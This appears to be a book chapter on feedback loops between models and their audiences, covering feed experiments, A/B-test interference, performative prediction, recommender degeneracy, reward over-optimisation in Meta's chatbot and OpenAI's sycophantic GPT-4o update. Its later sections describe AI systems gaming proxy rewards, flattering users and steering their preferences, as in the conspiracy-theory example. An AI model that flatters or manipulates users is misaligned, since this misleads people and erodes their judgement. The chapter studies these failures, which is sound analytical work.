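A randomised experiment should be able to isolate the effect of a feed. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave a random group of Facebook users a reverse-chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the ordinary algorithmic feed. In the results, published in *Science* in 2023, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. Many readers took this as evidence that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation, or at least does little to spread it.

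The ordinary feed changed during those months. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency changes around the presidential election of November 2020, some meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The published study did not report these changes. Using a separate Meta dataset on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the fraction of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until March 2021.

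If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is indexed to 100, the algorithmic feed's share is 59. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, and the algorithm's advantage would have been 22% instead of 41%. This calculation is rough, and the true correction could be quite different. The election fell nearly halfway through the experiment, so the changes can't have affected all of it. The two studies also define untrustworthy content differently, since Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets.

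The 24% figure comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so other events around the election may have affected it. Bagchi and colleagues therefore say only that the temporary changes may account for a considerable portion of the reported difference.

The original comparison still holds. Users were assigned at random, and those with the algorithmic feed saw a smaller share of untrustworthy content in those three months. But the result no longer shows that Facebook's usual algorithm has that effect, because the experiment didn't test the usual algorithm. Guess and colleagues had cautioned that a different ranking system might give different results. They had also registered their plans in advance, but Meta doesn't register changes to its feed, and the public still doesn't know the exact timing or effect of most of the 63 changes.

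A developer who tests a generator on someone else's platform has the same problem with less information. If the platform changes its ranking halfway through a three-month test, the result is an average over the old and new ranking systems, even though the old one is no longer in use.

### Why A/B tests mislead on a shared feed

An A/B test compares both versions under the same ranking. But its result can still be badly wrong about what will happen when everyone gets the new version, because the two versions affect each other, which statisticians call *interference*.

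One cause is competition for attention. X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, but a user sees only 35 of them, so when one post moves up, another moves down. Suppose 1,000 posts compete for 100,000 views a day, views are proportional to scores, and 2% of views lead to a share, whatever the post. A developer has a new generator whose posts score 1.5 instead of 1, and uses it for a random half of the posts.

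| | Score | Views per post | Shares per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test, all posts | 1 | 100 | 2.0 |
| During the test, old generator | 1 | 80 | 1.6 |
| During the test, new generator | 1.5 | 120 | 2.4 |
| After the launch, all posts | 1.5 | 100 | 2.0 |

The test shows a gain of 50%, and a larger sample would show the same gain. But it came entirely from views taken from the other half of the posts. Once every post comes from the new generator, all posts have the same score again, and each gets 100 views and 2 shares, as before.

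Usually some of the gain is real. If the new posts also raised the share rate from 2% to 2.2%, the test would show 2.64 shares against 1.6, a gain of 65%, while the launch would produce 2.2 against the original 2.0, a gain of 10%. Comparing shares per view would have given the correct 10%. Click-through rate is also measured per view, which is one reason to put more trust in the 6.7% gain from Meta's test of its advertisement writer, though Facebook's delivery system still chose who saw each advertisement. An advertiser who will never be more than a tiny part of the feed also really gains by taking views from others, and loses that gain only when competitors adopt the same tool.

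The other cause is that both versions supply training data to the same recommender. Suppose that 0.5% of viewers reply to posts from the old generator and 1% to posts from the new one, and that the recommender can't yet distinguish the two kinds. If a tenth of the posts come from the new generator, the recommender learns the average reply rate, 0.55%, and predicts it for both. With a reply weight of 20, each kind gets 0.11 points for replies, so the test finds no difference in reach. After a full launch, the recommender learns the 1% rate and gives the new posts 0.20 points, which lifts them above other content in the feed, a gain the test missed. The test also slightly raised the baseline, because the old posts would have received 0.10 points without it.

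Interference can therefore make a test overstate or understate the effect of a launch, and the developer usually can't tell which from the results. The platform is in a better position because it can control who sees each post, which someone who only publishes posts on X can't do. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X's code includes a mechanism, set to zero by default, that can withhold a fixed random fraction of post-and-viewer pairs for experiments.

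## When the model changes the trend it is trained on

The trends, users and recommender systems described so far changed independently of the model. A model that enough people use can also cause such changes, and the responses its developer collects for the next round of training then partly reflect the model's earlier output.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out what happens when a developer keeps retraining under these conditions. Economists had argued about a similar problem for decades. Oskar Morgenstern thought in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would inevitably change the activity it described, and so invalidate itself, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) review of the field, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied that a published forecast can still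 come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. When both lie between 0 and 1, a graph of the outcome against the forecast must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

A prediction can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two medical examples. A prediction that a patient will die can bring about the death if it leads doctors to withdraw treatment. A prediction that a patient will soon return to hospital can prevent the return if it leads staff to arrange extra care. Similarly, a recommender can make a video popular by predicting that it will be, while a generator can overuse a format it predicts will succeed until viewers tire of it.

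### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues write $\theta$ for the parameters of a model and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. They call $\mathcal{D}$ the *distribution map*. Ordinary machine learning assumes that $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the same for every $\theta$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a piece of data $z$, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

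$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z; \theta)$$

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all. A *performatively stable* model satisfies a different condition:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(z; \theta)$$

A model is stable if no other model does better on the data it brings about, so a developer who retrains it on fresh data gets the same model back. But another model would bring about different data, and might have a lower loss on that data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because nothing in the data gives a reason to change it.

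### A fashion that wears out

Suppose a generator writes a share $\theta$ of its posts in a fashionable style, and $z$ is the audience's response to that style, which can be negative if people complain. The more common the style becomes, the less people like it, so the mean response is $0.9 - b\theta$, where $b$ measures how strongly they tire of it. The developer's loss is

$$\ell(z;\theta) = -z\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$$

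The first term rewards using a style that people like, and the second penalises a lack of variety. At each retraining, the developer treats the latest responses as fixed. If the last model used the style for a share $\theta_t$ of its posts, the best share on its data is

$$\theta_{t+1} = 0.9 - b\,\theta_t$$

With $b = 0.5$, a generator that starts with a share of 0 moves to 0.9, because people respond well to a style they rarely see. The response then falls to 0.45, so the next share is 0.45, and the one after that is 0.675. The share eventually settles at 0.6, where the mean response is also 0.6.

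The best share is lower than the stable share of 0.6. With $b = 0.5$, the performative risk is $-0.9\theta + \theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0.45$. The risk there is −0.2025, compared with −0.18 at the stable share. The stable model overproduces the fashion because retraining doesn't account for people liking the style less as the model uses it more. To stay at 0.45, the developer would have to ignore the data, since people respond to that share with a mean of 0.675 and retraining would raise the share again.

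A quick test would also mislead the developer. Just after the share jumps from 0 to 0.9, before people tire of the style, the average loss is −0.405, which looks like a great success. Once people have reacted, the loss is 0, the same as if the generator had never used the style.

Retraining may not settle if people react more strongly. With $b = 1.2$ and the share kept between 0 and 1, the first retraining again gives a share of 0.9. The mean response then falls to −0.18, so the developer drops the style completely. People miss it, the response returns to 0.9, and the cycle repeats. The average risk over the cycle is about 0.28, which is worse than the risk of 0 from never using the style. A stable share still exists at about 0.41, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts exactly there. In the log, the cycle would look like public taste changing on its own.

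### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes. The distance between the old and new data distributions must be at most $\varepsilon$ times the change in $\theta$, where distance means how far one would have to shift the data, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The *strong convexity* $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The *smoothness* $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change.

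In the fashion example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, and $\varepsilon$ equals $b$ if everyone's response shifts by the same amount. The condition therefore holds for $b = 0.5$ and fails for $b = 1.2$. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is why the distances from 0.6 when $b = 0.5$ are 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075.

This is a theorem, so the only doubt is whether its assumptions hold. Perdomo and colleagues also show by counterexample that retraining can fail to converge if any one of them is missing. Strong convexity may be the hardest to satisfy. Suppose the developer drops the variety penalty and always puts every post in whichever style did better last time, and that the alternative style reliably gets 0.6. Even with $b = 0.5$, the fashionable style gets 0.9 when nobody uses it and 0.4 when everyone does, so the generator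 switches back and forth forever. Without strong convexity, this can happen no matter how weakly the audience reacts.

A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, like the penalty Meta used for its ad-writing model, should steady retraining somewhat. But a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining a language model will converge.

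The audience must also react gradually to changes in the model. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome flips from 1 to 0 as soon as $\theta$ reaches one half, and no stable model exists. A joke that people enjoy until it suddenly becomes embarrassing might behave like this.

The theorem also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, and that the audience has finished reacting before the next retraining. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes later work in which only part of the population reacts in each round. A slow reaction can help retraining settle. Suppose $b = 1.2$ and each round's response is halfway between the previous response and the one people would eventually give. Retraining from 0 then gives 0.9, 0.36 and 0.414, and settles near 0.41 instead of swinging between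 extremes.

How often to release a new model depends on the audience. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that releasing after every small update works well when the model has a weak effect on its data, while collecting more data between releases converges faster when the effect is strong. They also cite a 2023 result by Bertrand and colleagues that generative models learning from their own output converge if generated data make up a small enough part of later training data.

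### Learning from the audience or steering it

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the fashion example with $b = 0.5$, this bound is 1, the whole range of $\theta$, while the actual distance is 0.15. The bound is correct but useless here, and it becomes informative only when the audience reacts very weakly.

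Retraining can settle far from the best share when people like a style more as it becomes more common. Suppose their mean response is $0.2 + 0.5\theta$. Retraining then settles at a share of 0.4, with a risk of −0.08. The best share is 1, with a risk of −0.2, because using the style for everything makes it more popular, so retraining now underproduces the style.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of lowering the risk. If the current model is $\phi$, the risk of replacing it with $\theta$ is

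$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + [\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))]$$

where $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))$ is the average loss of model $\theta$ on the data that $\phi$ brings about. They call lowering the first term *learning* and lowering the bracket *steering*. When the share goes from 0.4 to 1, the first term is 0.1, worse than the present −0.08. The bracket is −0.3, so the whole gain comes from changing how the audience responds.

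One small account barely affects how common a style is, but many together can overuse it until the audience tires of it. Suppose a thousand developers all retrain on the same audience, whose response depends on their average share. If they start with the same share, they all follow the same path as the single developer. With $b = 0.5$ they settle at a share of 0.6. They would all do better at 0.45, but a developer that lowered its share alone would gain little because it would barely change the average.

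### Why the distribution map is hard to learn

To find the optimal model, a developer needs to know how the audience would respond to unreleased models. Checking for stability is much easier, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, because it requires only the data that results from releasing the current model.

One approach is to release several models, fit a formula for $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ to the results, and optimise against it. In the fashion example, shares of 0 and 0.9 give mean responses of 0.9 and 0.45. A developer who assumes a straight line can work out that $b = 0.5$ and go directly to the best share, 0.45. But the same two results would also fit an audience that doesn't mind the style until its share passes 0.6 and then quickly tires of it. The best share would then be 0.6, with a risk of −0.36, and the developer's choice of 0.45 would have a higher risk of −0.30.

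Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish this error, which comes from assuming the wrong kind of formula, from the error caused by having too few samples. More data from the same two models would reduce only the sampling error. Drift that the model didn't cause adds a further error. If the style was already going out of fashion between the two releases, the developer would attribute the whole decline to the model and overestimate $b$.

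Nearly all the experiments in this literature simulate the audience's reaction. Perdomo and colleagues, for instance, started from real credit records but used a formula to decide how applicants would alter their details to get a loan. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records a distribution map. Such a dataset would cover only the models that someone had released, and would be hard to reuse for a model with a different design. Collecting it could be expensive or unethical, and people may take years to adapt to a new lending model.

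Real data are easier to get when a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it is about. For example, some American school districts predict which students may not graduate and give them extra help. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention studies that use real data in such settings. Social media posts don't fit this case because the response to one post depends on how many similar posts people have already seen.

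### When people's interests change

People who have tired of a style may still like it in small amounts, and would respond well again if it became rare. A system can also change what people like. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), a team at DeepMind, studied this possibility in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. They describe a user's interest in an item $a$ at step $t$ by a number $\mu_t(a)$. In their simulations, the user clicks on a recommended item with probability $\sigma(\mu_t(a))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function used earlier for reward models. The interest then changes by a fixed step:

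$$\mu_{t+1}(a) = \begin{cases} \mu_t(a) + \delta(a) & \text{after a click} \\ \mu_t(a) - \delta(a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A user with an interest of 1 clicks about 73% of the time, so with a step of 0.01 the interest rises by about 0.0046 per showing on average. At −1 it falls by the same amount. The average change is zero only when the interest is exactly 0, and the first click or missed click moves it away from 0.

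Jiang and colleagues call an interest *strongly degenerate* if its distance from its starting value grows without limit, and *weakly degenerate* if that distance exceeds every limit at some time but may shrink again. They prove that an interest is strongly degenerate if its steps are bounded and, once it is far enough from zero in either direction, it keeps drifting outwards faster than some minimum rate. The result holds for any item the system keeps showing forever, so the recommender controls only how fast the interest degenerates.

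Interest that always drifts back towards 0 can still be weakly degenerate, because chance will eventually carry it past any limit. Weak degeneracy is therefore less alarming than it sounds. This matters for the simulations, which drew $\delta$ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so a click reduced interest in about half the items. Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item diverges, but their theorem on strong degeneracy covers only items with a positive $\delta$.

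Five simulated recommenders each chose 5 of 100 items at every step for 5,000 steps. All except the one that chose at random soon narrowed to the five items whose clicks reinforced interest most. Interests moved fastest under a recommender that knew every $\delta$ and always showed the items with the largest values. Adding a little noise to a recommender that knew the user's current interests made those interests move faster, because the noise helped it find items that were even more reinforcing. Larger amounts of noise slowed the movement.

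The best remedies were continual random exploration and a steady supply of new items, which can prevent any one item from appearing too often. A generator's endless supply of new posts may not help, because an "item" in the model can also be a whole category, so a thousand new posts in one style might count as the same item.

These results come from synthetic data, and the theory assumes that interest in one item has no effect on interest in another. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) argues that treating users and items as independent contradicts collaborative filtering, which recommends items based on the choices of similar users.

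### Two years of simulated retraining

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started with the purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of Last.fm, a music service, then simulated two more years of choices. Eight recommenders learned from the results every month. At each choice, a simulated user followed the recommender with a fixed probability, the *adoption rate*, and otherwise chose alone.

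At the end of the two years, users who had followed the recommender more often usually had more varied histories, especially on Last.fm. But Barlacchi and colleagues also tracked each simulation over time and found that individual variety fell steadily at every adoption rate in both datasets, which a comparison made only at the end would not have shown.

However, the simulation does not show that recommenders caused the decline, because variety also fell at an adoption rate of 0, when nobody followed recommendations. The decline may come partly from how the simulation assumes users behave. When they chose alone, 40% of the options they considered came from their own past favourites and another 40% from items popular with everyone. Also, the measure of variety records only how evenly people spread their choices over the items they consumed, so someone who buys two products equally often scores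 the same as someone who buys twenty equally often.

The effect on the whole market is clearer because it changed with the adoption rate. The Gini coefficient of total purchases is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for almost all sales. In the Amazon simulation with one of the recommenders, it rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. The changes were much smaller on Last.fm, so a developer can't assume that a feedback loop found on one platform will be equally strong on another.

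Field data are mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of the film site MovieLens in which the films recommended and the films people engaged with both became less varied over time, and a Facebook study in which users' own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. Barlacchi and colleagues cite studies of Spotify in which recommendations reduced the variety of people's listening, and other studies in which recommendations broadened individual choices. None of these findings shows whether people's interests changed, because a less varied history could also mean that the system had learned to serve the same tastes more accurately.

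### The incentive to change users

In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, the recommender that changed interests fastest also maximised long-run clicks. They had designed it to choose the items whose clicks raised interest most, and higher interest brought more clicks. A system designed only to maximise total future engagement can therefore also raise engagement by making its users easier to satisfy.

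One proposed remedy is to make the system *myopic*, so that it maximises only the immediate response. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Krueger and colleagues argued for this in 2020 to avoid the incentive to influence users. A myopic system has no incentive to accept a worse response today to make a user easier to please next month, and it cannot plan far enough ahead for some kinds of influence.

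But a short horizon can also leave out the later harm from influencing users. Suppose clickbait gets 10 clicks today and only 5 tomorrow because it has damaged the user's trust, while ordinary posts get 8 on both days. A system that maximizes clicks over one day chooses clickbait, and one that maximizes clicks over two days chooses ordinary posts, by 16 clicks to 15. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

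They also prove that a sufficiently long horizon creates an incentive to influence the user whenever doing so raises the long-run average reward above the best achievable without it. The theorem covers a simple case with two possible sets of preferences, predictable effects and a change that cannot be reversed. No horizon therefore removes every bad incentive, and the best one depends on which kinds of influence are possible in a given setting.

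### Whose preferences should count

If a system can change what people want, a developer has to decide whether to use the person's judgement of the result from before the change or after it. Carroll and colleagues express this choice by extending the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of decisions over time. In the ordinary version, a system's action in a given state leads to a new state and earns a reward according to a fixed rule. In their version, the reward rule $R_c$ depends on the person's *cognitive state* $c$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, so the same action can earn different rewards under different cognitive states. An action can also change $c$ as well as the outside world.

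They compare eight objectives that a developer might give such a system.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Ignores all earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences, and can still change the person |
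| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving them, and can still change the person |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | May leave little to do except nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
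| Privileged reward | One set that the developer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | One objection is enough to rule out an action |

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who doesn't want to see them and values each showing at −100. After one showing, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each further showing at +100. If the system leaves him alone, he returns to his original views. Suppose he initially values the system doing nothing at 0.

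Under real-time reward, the first showing gives a reward of −100 and each later one gives +100. The total is 0 over two steps, so the system gains nothing by influencing Bob, but it is 100 over three steps and 800 over ten. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement implicitly use this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

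ParetoUD prevents this outcome. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which requires the system's behaviour to score at least as well as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could have. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it can't improve under one set of preferences without making it worse under another. Any showing scores −100 under Bob's original preferences, so every policy that includes one fails. The system has to do nothing, even if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when they first interact and he asks for more.

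The same caution rules out influence that many people would welcome. Suppose a fitness app could persuade Bob to take up running, which he hates the idea of now but would come to love. If the numbers are the same as before, ParetoUD again requires the app to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can make the influence seem desirable without changing the formal structure. A rule that uses only this structure can't permit one case and forbid the other, so someone has to judge which influence is legitimate.

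Using only the person's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes. It changes his preferences even though the new ones earn it no reward.

The eight objectives don't cover every possibility, and Carroll and colleagues have not proved that a satisfactory one can't exist. Their small examples prove only that each of the eight can fail in some situation, not how often real systems would meet such situations. The examples also assume that the developer knows all of a person's possible preferences, what would change them, and what would have happened without the system. If someone has used a social network for ten years, there may be no clear answer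 to what would have happened without it. Knowing more about users would help with the calculations, but in Bob's case everything is known and his earlier and later selves still disagree.

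## User ratings and behaviour as a training signal in chatbots

A chatbot's developer sees more of how its audience responds than someone who publishes posts. Users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or correct it in their next message, and the developer can see whether they continue the conversation or return later. Ratings, corrections and behaviour could all serve as training signals, but they measure different things and come from different users.

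A rating rarely explains why the user liked or disliked an answer. A thumbs-down could mean that the answer was false, too long or unwelcome. A rating also applies to a single answer, whereas the standard reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, so developers need methods that can learn from separate good and bad examples. Users also choose whether to rate, and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, cautions that rated conversations may include a disproportionate share of problematic ones.

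Corrections carry more information. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, distinguish four kinds: rephrasing the request, pointing out that the answer is wrong, explaining how to fix it, and asking for something it left out, such as a label on a chart's y-axis. In the conversations they labelled by hand, feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages from one collection and 30 of 34 from another, and it was more common later in the conversation. This feedback comes from people who still want the answer, since those who give up don't leave corrections.

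Users rarely praised the chatbot within conversations, and some of the praise came from people developers would not want to please. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. One collection came from a site for comparing chatbots, where many of these users were trying to get a model to break its rules and praised it when it complied.

Nearly all users leave a record of behaviour, including those who never rate anything, but behaviour is the hardest signal to interpret. Someone who asks when a shop closes has no reason to continue after getting the right answer, but will ask a second question if the answer is vague. A person may return the next day because the chatbot was useful, or out of habit. Continuing is a better sign when the chatbot is meant to entertain, so social chatbots are better suited to this kind of measurement.

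### Meta's engagement tests

Nie and colleagues tested new versions of Meta's social chatbot in seven-day A/B tests, typically giving the new version to 10% of traffic and the current one to another 10%. They measured engagement in two ways:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{Y}_i \qquad\qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of users in the group, $\bar{Y}_i$ is the fraction of periods in the test week in which user $i$ engaged, and $S_i$ is that user's total engagement over the week. $A_i$ is 1 if the user engaged at least once and 0 otherwise. Breadth therefore rises when users engage in more periods, and depth is the average amount of engagement among those who engaged. The definitions do not specify which actions count as engagement.

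Depth, the average number of messages per user, can fall when a chatbot becomes more popular. Suppose 100 regular users send 30 messages each in a week, and a new version also attracts 50 newcomers who send 6 each. Total messages rise from 3,000 to 3,300, but depth drops from 30 to 22, so it is safer to read the two numbers together.

Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved engagement. The largest gains over the previous version were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

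Because Meta assigned users at random, this is strong evidence that the new versions increased engagement for a week. Training wasn't the only cause, though. Version 9 could generate pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only chatbot, and version 10 began to offer pictures unprompted, which helped to raise breadth by another 2.1%. A week is also too short to show whether people will tire of a new style.

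Using recent data produced one of the clearest gains. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on prompts from conversations with the latest version and, separately, on prompts from conversations with older versions. Training on the recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This fits the earlier finding that Meta's reward models lost much of their accuracy on the next batch of data.

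### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

Before releasing a version, the team calculated its *win rate*, how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's for the same prompt. A win rate of 50% means no difference. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%.

Version 12 reached 70.7% on user traffic, so the reward model predicted an unusually large improvement. In the A/B test, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

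The win rate on internal traffic, which came from conversations with contractors and Meta's own specialists, had fallen to 43.7%, meaning the reward model preferred the old version there. Version 12 had apparently learned what scored well in one kind of conversation without becoming more engaging in general. This is over-optimisation in Lambert's sense. A reward model learns from replies that earlier versions wrote, so its scores become less reliable as a new version's replies diverge from those.

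Emojis alone can't explain version 12's failure, unless people had tired of them by then. Version 12 did use a lot of them, which can make replies look templated, but emoji use had already jumped in version 11, which had one of the best results in the series.

Afterwards, Nie and colleagues adopted a ceiling of 65% for the win rate, with 60% as the ideal, so a model can be rejected for scoring too well. The ceiling limits how far a single version can move before the team collects new conversations, retrains the reward model and checks the result with real users. Several small improvements can add up to a large one, and a mistake sets the team back only one step.

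Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. But one failure and three successes are little evidence for an exact number, and the team had also changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce emojis. The 65% figure is best read as a rule of thumb for this product and these reward models. The gap between the two win rates may have been the more informative warning, and the team now also treats a large gap as a sign of trouble.

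### Four biases in user signals

The main reward in Meta's system came from trained annotators. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether users would continue within ten minutes of a reply, react to it with a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write feedback. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and thumbs-up agreed well with the annotators' reward model, and both trended upward from version 7 to version 12.

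These results made the two signals look like good proxies, although the upward trend ended with the version that failed. The team found four biases that a chatbot could exploit if it were trained directly on these signals.

Users often don't rate a clarifying question, but give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on these ratings learns to favour long answers over asking questions. For example, when someone asks for a birthday message and the chatbot asks who it is for, the question makes the message better, but the user rates only the message.

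People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. The training data then links good ratings to warm, flattering replies, without showing that the user was rating the conversation as a whole.

The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose 90% of ratings in role-play are positive and 60% in image generation. A model can then predict ratings fairly well by recognising the type of conversation, without learning anything about the quality of replies. A chatbot trained on that model's scores may be able to raise them by making an ordinary conversation sound more like role-play.

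When earlier turns had pleased or annoyed a user, the models gave too much weight to that mood and too little to the latest reply. A poor reply to a pleased user could therefore score higher than a good reply to an annoyed one.

More data would not remove any of these biases, because they come from when and why people rate. Meta kept the predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but used them only to help choose which of several chatbot replies to a prompt became a training example. This limits the choice to replies that an existing model already produces, whereas reinforcement learning would keep pushing the chatbot towards replies with the highest predicted scores. Nie and colleagues consider the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open problem.

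### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added user ratings to the reward for reinforcement learning in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The tendency to please users by flattering or agreeing with them is called *sycophancy*. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

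OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. The company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

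A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of $w$ and the primary signal has $1 - w$, the honest answer leads by

$$0.2(1 - w) - 0.4w = 0.2 - 0.6w$$

The honest answer scores higher overall when user ratings have 20% of the weight and lower when they have 40%. The primary signal scores the honest answer higher in both cases, but ratings outweigh it once they have more than a third of the weight.

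OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings. It initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that several may have contributed in combination. The ratings are a plausible main cause, since OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, but its account doesn't prove that they were.

Before the update was released, automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those that could block a release measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results and released the update.

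The A/B test was a weak check on this change because it measured whether users liked the model, which they did. OpenAI's tests of this kind use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up by flattering people should do well on the ratings and probably on the side-by-side preferences.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people come to dislike flattery over time, but less so if they keep returning for it.

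A New York Times investigation suggests that the focus on return rates contributed to ChatGPT's sycophancy. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success. A candidate version labelled "HH" internally did best in A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic, but management approved it.

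The two accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, whereas the newspaper reported a specific warning about sycophancy. In both accounts, staff had doubts, but favourable user data outweighed them. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the A/B test looks good.

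### How people rate flattery

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it can't show how much people reward flattery itself. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone they knew and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Each person was randomly assigned a version that took their side or one that didn't.

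Participants rated the sycophantic version of the chatbot about 9% higher for answer quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. But it also left them 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

In the other two experiments, participants read a short story about a conflict and imagined being the person a large online community had judged to be in the wrong. The effects on their judgement were larger. Participants told that a human had written the answer trusted it more than those told that an AI had, but the sycophantic answer influenced both groups about equally.

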